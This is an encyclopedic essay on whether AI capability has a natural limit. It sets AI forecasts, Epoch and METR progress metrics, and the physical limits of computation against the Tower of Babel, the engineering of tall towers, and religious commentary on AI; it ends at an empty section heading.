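# Whether AI capability can grow without limit, and how it compares with the Tower of Babel and other grand projects

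## The claim that AI has no natural limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs or proving theorems. Most of the leading systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then follow instructions in ordinary language. Their capability, measured by the tasks they complete, has risen quickly in the 2020s. This rise has brought back the old question of whether machine intelligence has a limit.

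People often approach the question by comparing AI with great physical projects. A favourite is the Tower of Babel, the tower in the Book of Genesis whose top was to reach the heavens. Polonetsky and Tene (2026), in *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, call it the oldest story we have about technology. The comparison can also serve to set AI apart from the tower, in a common line of thought that runs like this:

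1. A tower needs ground to stand on and material strong enough to carry its weight, so every tower has a greatest possible height.
2. Software takes up no space of its own. Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost, and programmers can keep improving it.
3. Therefore the growth of AI has no natural stopping point.

Premise 1 is true. Premise 2 is true of a program as a string of symbols, but a running program occupies chips, uses electricity and gives off heat, and a copy can do extra work only if it has a machine to run on. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that space and strength of material are the only things that could stop growth. AI may well be free of the limits that apply to a tower and still have others.

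### What AI growth is made of

AI needs compute as the Tower of Babel needed bricks. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people compare them by order of magnitude, a factor of ten. A job of 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude bigger than one of 10^25.

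Developers use compute for training, which sets a model's internal numbers from data or practice, and for inference, which means running the trained model to get answers. Copying a model takes almost no compute, but each copy uses compute for every answer it produces.

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that give the same capability for less compute. Effective compute multiplies this gain by the growth in compute itself. If a laboratory uses ten times as many FLOP as before and finds a method that needs only a quarter as many for the same result, its effective compute is forty times what it was. "Improving" in premise 2 refers to gains like this factor of four, and the argument needs them to continue forever. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against this on the grounds that nobody is likely to train a billion internal numbers with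 one subtraction. Training must take some minimum amount of work, which the essay does not estimate.

The word "natural" in the conclusion is also ambiguous, because a limit can be hard or practical. A hard limit, such as the speed of light, comes from physical law or mathematics, and no amount of money or ingenuity can remove it. A practical limit comes from cost, supply, time or human decisions, and it may move. For example, new factories can end a shortage of chips. AI could be far from any hard limit and still stop growing because nobody will pay for the next tenfold increase in scale.

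### Good's machine and Kelly's list

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". AI speeding up the development of better AI is now called recursive self-improvement. Good expected the explosion to leave human intelligence far behind, which requires that machine intelligence can rise far above the human level, but not that it can grow without limit.

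The American writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, attacked the endless version directly. He listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive soon and take over:

- AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate.
- Engineers will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like the human one.
- They can make human intelligence in silicon.
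- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- Once a superintelligence exists, it can solve most human problems.

Kelly found no evidence for any of them. He argued against unlimited expansion by analogy, reasoning that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason is probably finite too. He then asked why the limit should be far above human intelligence rather than at our level.

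The analogy supports less than Kelly wanted it to. Speed does have a maximum, but light travels about thirty million times as fast as a sprinter, so knowing that a quantity is finite doesn't show how much room it has left to grow.

His other objection is harder to answer. He wrote that intelligence consists of many abilities and can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is unintelligent in most other ways. If he is right, "without limit" has no clear meaning until someone says which ability is growing and how to measure it.

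### Three claims inside "no limit"

People who say AI has no limit may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim that AI has no natural limit may mean that growth has no limit at all. A single hard limit would refute this. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes the same point about exponential growth, noting that anyone who predicts it will continue must assume there will be no constraint, while the opposing side needs only one. The relevant evidence is in physics and mathematics. No AI test result could establish the claim, because a system that has a limit but is still far below it would pass the same test.

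People who say AI has no natural limit may mean that a limit exists but lies far above human ability. Supporting this claim would require evidence of how far the human brain falls short of what is physically possible, and of whether more compute keeps increasing capability past the human level. Informed people disagree about it. In *Superintelligence*, a blog post answering a newspaper article of January 2022, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves, because brains are complex machines and an artificial one could have more memory, more data and fewer biases. He thought it "far from certain" that anyone could build AI wildly more intelligent than people. He noted that exponentially growing difficulty blocks progress on many computing problems, and that nobody has yet found the limits of intelligence.

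*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* sets the ceiling much lower, at about the level of a very intelligent person who holds all of human knowledge in their head. It argues that AI learns from what people have written down, and that anything beyond that has to come from experiments, which take time in the real world. One reader replied that the curve would flatten, but "at far stronger than human level", noting that neurons fire only 1 to 100 times a second while computers run much faster, and that the human brain has to fit through a birth canal. That is decent evidence that evolution did not reach a physical maximum, but it does not answer the point about experiments, because a faster thinker still has to wait for cells in a dish to grow. The essay's prediction that the flattening would come "quite soon" is also weak, because its figures are several years old and measured progress has since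 sped up.

Or they may mean only that growth will continue at today's rate. This is a forecast about the next few years, and it depends on current trends, on supplies of chips, electricity, money and data, and on people's willingness to keep providing them. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes the AI boom as a series of bets that the technology, the demand for it, and the supply of chips, power and data will keep growing along ever-steeper curves. The article notes that every such curve in the real world has flattened sooner or later, and it treats the number of doublings left as the open question.

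A forecast of steady growth can fail even if AI has no ceiling, because each gain may take more effort than the last. The logarithm of a number, for example, has no maximum, but raising it by one (in base ten) requires a number ten times as large. Conversely, a system with quite a low ceiling can grow at full speed for years before the ceiling has a visible effect.

### Why the two kinds of curve look alike early on

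Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period. Logistic, or S-shaped, growth starts the same way but slows as the quantity nears a ceiling, as bacteria do when they fill their dish. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period reaches 2^*t* after *t* periods. If it has a ceiling *K*, the logistic formula gives *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 2^(−*t*)) instead. The table compares growth without a ceiling to growth under ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

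| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 9,906 |

After five periods the columns differ by about 3%, so an observer whose measurements are off by 5% could not tell which one they were measuring. The difference is plain by the tenth period, but the lower curve is already halfway to its ceiling. A good fit to an exponential over the past few years is therefore weak evidence about where the curve ends.

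The table also shows that raising the ceiling tenfold delays the halfway point by only about 3.3 periods, because 3.3 doublings make a factor of ten. Even if the limit is very high, continued exponential growth would therefore reach it fairly soon.

### How fast AI is moving in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one of the broadest measures of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into a single number for general capability. The zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

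The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in about 17 months. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the pace increased by 90%, starting in April 2024. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but by Epoch AI's count no model since has stayed on top for much more than three months.

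Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends largely on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, in skilled-human time, a model can complete at a stated success rate. If that relationship still holds, the index's straight-line rise of 14 points a year means the time horizon is doubling about every four months. At that rate, AI would reach a ceiling a thousand times above today's time horizon in about three and a half years. Kelly complained in 2017 that nobody could show him any AI output that was growing exponentially. The time horizon is one, though it covers only one of the many abilities he had in mind.

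The index has no maximum score because of how the scale is built, as with chess ratings, so the lack of a maximum is not evidence about AI. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from about 133 to 138, a gap equal to more than four months of progress at the current pace. Scores can shift when Epoch refits the index to new data, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in its statistical method, so scores from different editions may not match exactly.

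Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the index in November 2026. OpenAI released Astra on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch also gave these two and four other models real tasks from its own office, and that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model can therefore have a record score on the index and still fall short at an ordinary job.

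Figures from inside the companies suggest fast progress but differ on how fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents, AI systems that carry out a task on their own, succeeded at 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. Success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, which roughly fits Kelly's picture of many separate abilities.

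According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to limits.

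The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from the company data. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is compatible with the doubling of OpenAI's success rate, because a model's chance of finishing a three-hour task can rise from 25% to 50% while the length of task it finishes 80% of the time rises much less.

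## What limits a tower, and what the Babel story says

The story of the Tower of Babel is told in Genesis 11:1–9. All people speak one language. They settle on a plain in Shinar, in what is now Iraq, where they bake bricks and lay them with bitumen. They decide to build a city and a tower "whose top may reach unto heaven", to make a name for themselves and to stay together. God comes down to look, sees one people with one language, and concludes that "nothing will be restrained from them". He confuses their speech and scatters them over the earth, and they stop building the city.

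The builders stop work because they can no longer understand each other, not because the tower fails. In a rabbinic retelling that Polonetsky and Tene cite, one builder asks his partner for an axe, gets a shovel, and attacks him. God's remark in verse 6 comes close to a claim of unlimited growth, since he expects the builders to achieve whatever they plan next.

Genesis contains no figure for the tower's height, and some scholars read "reach unto heaven" as an idiom for something very tall. Later writers gave heights of about 212 m (the Third Apocalypse of Baruch), nearly 2.5 km (the Book of Jubilees), and 5.9 km (the Florentine chronicler Giovanni Villani, around 1300).

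### The tower at Babylon

The story is probably based on a real building. National Geographic reports that historians and archaeologists generally identify it as Etemenanki, a ziggurat (stepped temple tower) of the god Marduk in Babylon. They do so mostly because of its location, since it was a tall tower in a city whose Hebrew name was Babel. The link is an inference, and the Assyriologist A. R. George notes in *The Tower of Babel* that at least one scholar has criticised it.

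The width of Etemenanki is well established. Excavators measured the base at 91.48 by 91.66 m, according to Livius' *Etemenanki (the "Tower of Babel")*. The archaeologist Hansjörg Schmid returned to the site in 1962 and found the remains of three successive towers, each enclosing the last. The oldest, made of mud brick, was about 65 m wide, the next was about 73 m, and the outermost, which had a shell of baked brick, was about 91 m.

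The height is much less certain, because later people levelled the tower. The usual figure, also 91 m, comes from a clay tablet that a scribal apprentice copied from an older text in 229 BC. George thinks the text began as mathematics exercises for trainee surveyors. It converts the same measurements between systems of units, including a long cubit that working surveyors had probably abandoned by the late seventh century BC. He concludes that the dimensions are an ideal and do not come from a survey of the finished building. According to *La ziggurat de Babylone*, a French study of the monument, the scribe also seems to have left out the line for the sixth stage, so modern editors have to supply its measurements.

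A carved stone in the Schøyen Collection shows a king beside a seven-storey tower, labelled as Etemenanki, that is as high as it is wide. This gives some support to the tall version, though the sculptor may have carved an ideal rather than the actual building. In 2005 Juan Luis Fenollós, Fernando Vegas and Camilla Mileto argued that a 91 m tower would have put two to three times as much pressure on its bricks as comparable buildings of the period did. They proposed a height of 66 m, with 54 m for the terraces and 12 m for the temple on top. The evidence reasonably supports a range of 66 to 91 m.

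Gravity and decay did some harm to Etemenanki. King Nabopolassar, who rebuilt it in the late seventh century BC, recorded that he had found it weak and badly buckled. But war and politics did more harm than either. The Assyrian king Sennacherib claimed to have destroyed the tower in 689 BC, and Alexander the Great had his army clear the later ruin so that it could be rebuilt, but he died before the rebuilding began.

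### How high brick can go

Crushing is the easiest kind of failure to calculate. The bricks at the bottom of a tower carry the weight of everything above them. A straight column with base area *A*, height *h* and density *ρ* weighs *ρAhg*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². This weight rests on the area *A*, so the pressure at the bottom is *ρgh*. The column crushes itself when the pressure reaches the strength of the material, *σ*, which happens at a height of

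*h* = *σ* / (*ρg*)

The area cancels out of the formula. A thicker column can carry more weight, but its own weight increases in the same proportion, so making it thicker doesn't raise the limit.

Fired brick can take a pressure of about 40 megapascals (40 million newtons per square metre) and has a density of about 1,900 kg per cubic metre. A brick tower with straight walls could therefore be about 2,146 m tall before its weight crushed the bricks at the bottom. The engineer J. E. Gordon did this calculation for the Tower of Babel in his book *Structures* and also got 2.1 km. The tower in the Book of Jubilees is slightly taller than this limit, so it could not have straight walls.

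Structural steel with a strength of 350 MPa and a density of 7,850 kg per cubic metre could reach about 4.5 km. Sun-dried mud brick, at roughly 2 MPa and 1,700 kg per cubic metre, could reach only about 120 m, which makes the doubts about a 91 m Etemenanki easier to understand. All these figures are optimistic, because a slender column bends and topples before it crushes, and mortar makes a brick wall weaker than its bricks.

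Builders can make a tower taller by narrowing it towards the top. A cone has a third of the volume of a straight column with the same base and height, so the average pressure on its base is a third as large, and a brick cone could stand about 6.4 km high. Gordon remarked that with tapering walls, the men of Shinar could have run short of oxygen before the weight crushed their bricks.

A curved taper does better still. The idea is to widen each level just enough to carry what is above it. Let *A* now stand for the area of the tower at some level. Going down by a small distance *dx* adds a weight of *ρgA dx*, and the extra area *dA* has to support it:

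*σ dA* = *ρgA dx*

The wider the tower already is, the more it has to widen in the next step down. Growth in proportion to the existing size is exponential, so over a total height *h*

base area / top area = exp(*ρgh* / *σ*)

For fired brick, the area grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 2,146 m of height. The table shows the results for a tower topped by a platform 10 m square.

| Height | Base area as a multiple of the top | Side of the base |
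|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.6 | 13 m |
| 5 km | 10 | 32 m |
| 10 km | 106 | 103 m |
| 20 km | 11,000 | 1.1 km |
| 30 km | 1.2 million | 11 km |

Under this formula, a tower can be any height. Each additional 4.9 km multiplies the base area by ten and, for a tall tower, the total amount of brick by about ten. Height therefore grows with the logarithm of the material, much as AI capability appears to grow with the logarithm of compute.

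The base of a tapering tower must grow exponentially with its height, and it soon becomes absurdly large. Stronger brick only slows this growth. A brick tower 60 km high would need a base of about 139 million square kilometres, nearly the whole land surface of the Earth. The formula is no longer accurate for a tower that wide, and the rock underneath would give way long before the tower reached that size. Every tower therefore still has a maximum height, but a tapering tower reaches it because the ground runs out.

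### Why real skyscrapers stop sooner

The Burj Khalifa in Dubai has been the tallest building in the world since 2010. It is 828 m high, according to Gulf News' *Jeddah Tower crosses 116 floors, aims for completion by end-2028* (2026). Crushing is not what limits the height of skyscrapers, since the Burj Khalifa is built of steel and concrete and is still well under half the height a straight brick column could reach before crushing under its own weight.

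Wind is a harder problem. Centrum.cz's *Jeddah Tower roste ke kilometru výšky* (2026) explains that air flowing past a tall building forms eddies that break away from alternating sides, each giving the building a small sideways push. If the pushes come in time with the building's natural sway, they add up, making people on the upper floors feel sick and putting large extra loads on the structure. The problem grows quickly with height, because the wind is stronger and steadier higher up and a slender tower is more flexible.

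Wind is a practical limit, and designers have already raised it by changing the building's outline from floor to floor, so that the eddies don't all break away at the same moment. For the 632 m Shanghai Tower, Gensler, its architects, tested models with the façade twisted by between 90 and 210 degrees. The best had a twist of 120 degrees and narrowed by 55% towards the top, which cut the wind load by up to 24% compared with a plain box. The Jeddah Tower, under construction in Saudi Arabia, has three wings that narrow all the way up for the same reason, according to Antena 3's *Turnul Jeddah a atins înălțimea celor mai înalți zgârie-nori*.

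Lifts also limit a tower's height. A taller building has more people to carry, and each shaft takes up space on every floor it passes through. A lift rope also has to hold up its own weight, just as the base of a tower has to bear the weight above it. The Jeddah Tower will have 59 lifts, according to Soha's *Tái khởi động xây dựng tòa nhà cao hơn Landmark 81*.

Shafts and thick walls leave less floor to rent, and in a tapering tower the highest floors are the smallest. Each extra storey therefore tends to cost more and earn less than the one below it. An owner who only wants the record can't avoid this problem by adding a very long mast, because the database that ranks tall buildings counts a structure as a building only if usable floors take up at least half its height, according to Skyscraper Center's *Jeddah Tower* page.

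The Jeddah Tower shows how much money matters. It is designed to stand just over 1,000 m tall, which would make it the first building to reach a kilometre. The structural engineer Peronto (2026), in *Jeddah Tower Construction Update*, calls its structure "simplicity itself", with no columns and no floor beams. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal announced the project in August 2011 and promised to build it in 36 months. Construction began in 2013 and stopped in January 2018 with 63 floors complete, a height builders in New York had passed by the 1930s. Work resumed in January 2025, after the owners signed a contract worth about $1.9 billion to finish it. Siasat's *Jeddah Tower reaches 100th floor on path to world height record* attributes the delays to money, changes of contractor, the COVID-19 pandemic and technical problems.

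The tower has since risen quickly. Kim (2026) reports in *Future world's tallest building about to hit major construction milestone* that it reached 100 floors in April 2026 and 121 floors, or 484 m, by late October, when the contractor was adding about four floors a month. At the start of December it was still approaching 500 m, according to TradeArabia's *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones* (2026).

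An architect on the project told Kim that an August 2028 opening was "nominally" still on track. A month earlier, according to Gulf News, the developer's chief executive had moved the opening to late 2028 because of rising costs. Gulf News lists 157 planned floors, while the Skyscraper Center lists 167.

### Babel as an argument about AI

Writers who compare AI with the Tower of Babel mainly make moral arguments about pride, power and the limits people ought to accept. They seldom estimate how capable AI can become.

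Joanna Ng, a technologist and former head of research at IBM Canada, comes closest to doing so. In *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today’s Tower of Babel* (Christianity Today, 2020), she compares the tower to a "singleton", a single superintelligent decision-maker too powerful for anything else to threaten. She regards both as attempts to gain supremacy, glory and independence from God for humanity. She would prefer AI that works alongside people to AI that replaces them.

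Ng also cites a 2016 survey in which experts gave a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2105, and asks whether it is a matter of time or "unattainable by nature". Her technical reason for doubt is that the AI of 2020 solved narrow problems and found correlations without discovering causes. The point about narrowness is weaker now, since one language model can work in many fields. Her other reason is religious. She believes that humans are made up of spirit, soul and body, and that AI can copy only a fragment of their intelligence. Even if this is true, it sets no clear limit on capability, because a machine without a spirit might still do better than people at any task anyone can test.

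The best-known use of the story is in a more recent work, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). The pope presents AI as a choice between two building projects. People can build a new Babel or follow Nehemiah, who in the Bible organises the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls and gives each family a section to repair. He warns of a "Babel syndrome", the worship of profit at the expense of the weak, and rejects the idea that a single language, even a digital one, could turn everything about a person into data.

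He also asks for restraint. The Boston Pilot's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* quotes him as saying that a slower pace in adopting AI can sometimes be responsible and need not mean opposing progress. He wants politics to be capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating". This would be a practical limit that people choose, whether or not AI has a ceiling. The case for it is stronger if AI has no nearby limit of its own.

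Polonetsky and Tene, who write about privacy law, find sharper warnings in the rabbinic tradition. In one old commentary, the tower has grown so tall that a brick takes a year to reach the top. When a brick falls, the builders weep, but when a worker falls to his death, nobody stops. Polonetsky and Tene apply the story to workers displaced by AI, and to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Polonetsky and Tene also read Babel as a story about concentrated power. The builders fear being scattered, so they want one city and one name for everybody. Rabbi Jonathan Sacks saw this as the Bible's first criticism of empire, and the scattering as a return to the right course. Polonetsky and Tene argue that two governments, about six companies and a handful of individuals now hold most of the compute, money and talent behind advanced AI. They conclude that differences between countries' AI rules may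 be a safeguard worth keeping.

Their last warning is that a very capable AI could design markets and institutions that work efficiently but that people can no more understand than ants can understand the bond market. They assume, without offering evidence, that AI can rise far above the human level. The comparison with Babel also fails in an important respect. Work on the tower stopped because its builders lost their common language, whereas AI systems could keep working after people had ceased to understand them.

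Cathleen Chopra-McGowan (2026), a scholar of the Hebrew Bible, argues in *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I* that the pope misreads the story as a tale of people who forget where their power comes from. In verse 6, she points out, God is worried because the builders really are powerful. She connects this to the story of Adam and Eve, in which God keeps immortality from human beings, and argues that God confuses the builders' language to stop them from gathering too much power. She thinks the more relevant warning for AI is that a world with a single language is easier to monitor and control.

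She is also wary of Nehemiah as a model. Her America Magazine article notes that he boasts of beating men who had married outside the community and pulling out their hair, and that walls shut people out as well as protect those inside.

Her reading matters for the question of limits, although she doesn't raise it. If pride had made the builders overestimate what they could do, the story would suggest that AI developers are likely to fail too. But if the builders were succeeding until God stepped in, the story gives no reason to think that AI capability will stop growing on its own.

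## Physical limits on a computer: energy, speed, density and distance

Software takes up space even when nobody is running it, contrary to a premise of the argument that AI has no natural limit. Each bit of a program, a 0 or a 1, has to be the state of some physical object, such as the charge on a tiny capacitor or the magnetisation of a spot on a disk. Running the program means changing those states billions of times a second. Physics therefore limits how many bits fit into a region, how fast they can change, and how little heat the changes can give off.

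Most of these hard limits are very far above what present machines can do. The type of transistor in today's chips and the time signals take to travel between chips set much lower limits.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 J. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, could power about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

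The physicist Seth Lloyd explained where the limit comes from in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). In an isolated physical system, two different starting states never lead to the same end state. Erasing a bit leaves it at 0 whether it began as 0 or 1, so the difference between the two histories must survive somewhere else. Either the computer has only moved the information to another bit, or the information has gone into the random motion of molecules as heat.

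An operation that loses no information has no such minimum energy use. One example is NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In the 1950s, John von Neumann guessed incorrectly that every logical operation uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits per joule. In surroundings at 300 K, however, cooling the computer uses at least as much energy as it saves. Erasing a bit at 3 K takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to pump each joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K.

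### Energy, speed and memory

Landauer's limit concerns energy that turns into heat. A separate limit, which Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin derived from quantum mechanics, concerns the energy present in a system while it works. A system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level needs at least this long to change from one state to a clearly different one:

Δ*t* = *πħ* / (2*E*)

Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.055 × 10^−34 joule seconds. Inverting the formula gives a maximum of 2*E*/*πħ* operations per second, or 6 × 10^33 for each joule. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't raise this total, because each part then works more slowly.

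An electron in a chemical bond typically has an energy of about one electronvolt, which allows about 10^15 changes per second. A 2 GHz chip's clock ticks 2 × 10^9 times a second, so electrons in ordinary matter could in principle switch about 500,000 times faster.

The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit earlier. Using Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², he calculated a maximum of *mc*²/*h* bits per second for a computer of mass *m*, where *h* is 2*πħ*, or 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misread the quantum relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin formula gives a figure exactly four times as high for the same mass, so the dispute hardly affects the scale of the limit.

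Memory has a maximum too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius *R* containing total energy *E* can hold at most

*I* = 2*πRE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *c* is the speed of light. A kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere could therefore hold no more than about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound. Squeezing the same kilogram into a black hole would shrink its radius to 1.5 × 10^−27 m and its capacity to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, because the bound falls along with the radius.

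Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer he called the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He estimated its memory from the greatest entropy a kilogram can have in that volume, since entropy measures the number of distinct states a system can be in. This gave about 2 × 10^31 bits, far below the Bekenstein bound.

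A real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed. At that speed, its memory would be a ball of radiation at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd likened to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine would also have to correct its own errors and get rid of the resulting heat through its surface. Lloyd calculated that it could tolerate no more than one error in 10^10 operations, and that even at that rate about 4 × 10^26 watts would flow through it, roughly the output of the Sun.

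He also considered ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit that changed 10^15 times a second, the kilogram would perform 10^40 operations per second. A 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin chips performs 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers. Even if each FLOP took a thousand of Lloyd's operations, the kilogram would be nearly 16 orders of magnitude faster than the data centre.

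Heat would keep the one-kilogram computer far below the speed limit. If each of those 10^40 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit would require about 3 × 10^19 watts, over a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Moving data in and out would also be slow. At 10^12 bits per second, reading a memory of only 10^23 bits would take thousands of years.

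The claim that AI can grow with no limit at all is therefore false for any computer of finite size and energy. The limits on speed and memory are too remote to help much in predicting where AI might stop, but energy efficiency sets a nearer limit.

### How far present chips are from the ceiling

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that irreversible chips could become about 3 million times more energy-efficient, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, before reaching Landauer's limit. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Intermediate calculations erase a few more, bringing the total to about 10 per FLOP. Landauer's limit allows 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, so a perfect irreversible chip could perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. The best chips at the time performed about 10^13.

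Forethought, a research organisation, calls this a rough note, and its least certain figure is the number of erasures per FLOP. If a circuit needed 100, the ceiling would fall by a factor of ten, which would still leave a lot of room for improvement.

The 2026 hardware barely changes the result. By NVIDIA's figures, the 100-megawatt Rubin site delivers 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 8-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10^13 with 4-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure is 6.6 orders of magnitude below Forethought's ceiling. This gap seems to have grown slightly because the new figures are based on the power used by the entire site, including its cooling and networks. The chip alone would deliver more FLOP per joule.

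Today's transistors have a much lower ceiling on energy efficiency. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that ceiling for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all digital chips. A CMOS chip represents bits as electric charge and turns almost all of that charge's energy into heat whenever a bit changes.

They added up two costs for each FLOP, the energy of switching transistors and the energy of charging the wires between them:

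*E* = *QN* + *CLMV*²

*Q* is the energy per switch and *N* the number of switches. *C* is the capacitance of a wire per metre (how much charge it takes up for each volt), *L* the average length of a wire, *M* the number of wires and *V* the voltage. The authors gave each quantity a range:

- A switch costs 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 J, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, because a transistor that ran any closer to the limit would lose its bit to thermal noise too often.
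- A 4-bit FLOP takes 30 to 3,000 switches. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, but a real chip also needs circuits to control it.
- The voltage could fall from about 0.7 V to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.1 V. In theory transistors can work at 0.036 V, but "on" and "off" would then differ only about fourfold in current, and correcting the errors would probably eat up the savings.
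- Wires could get shorter as transistors shrink. Their capacitance per centimetre, however, had hardly changed since 2007.

Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gave a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. The authors assumed that the cost of a FLOP grows with the square of the number of bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is a sixteenth of that, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. (They also give *kT* ln 2 as 4 × 10^−21 J, which is really *kT*, but the slip is small next to ranges this wide.)

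The table puts both ceilings on the same scale, using the assumption about squares to convert the CMOS figure.

| | 8-bit FLOP per joule | Multiple of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, 2026 | 7 × 10^12 | 1 |
| CMOS ceiling, Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^15 | 170 |
| Landauer's limit, Forethought | 3 × 10^19 | 4 million |

The CMOS ceiling is a practical limit. Ho and colleagues excluded optical links, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might exceed that ceiling. Landauer's limit applies to every technology that erases bits.

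Transistors have improved since 2023, but the number on each piece of silicon has only about doubled. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. Rubin has 336 billion, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*, but they are split across two pieces of silicon. Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap that projects the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

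With 16-bit numbers, the H100 chip delivers about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule and the whole Rubin site about 1.6 × 10^12. Only the Rubin figure includes site overheads, so the comparison understates Rubin's improvement, but much of the recent gain clearly comes from using shorter numbers. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes NVIDIA's progress from 8-bit numbers in 2023 to 4-bit numbers, and then to hardware that skips values close to zero. This source of gains will run out, because going from 4 bits to 1 takes only two more halvings.

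Since 2000, the energy efficiency of computers has doubled about every 2.7 years, according to research that Ho and colleagues cite. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, and reaching Landauer's limit would take nearly 60.

### Computing without erasing

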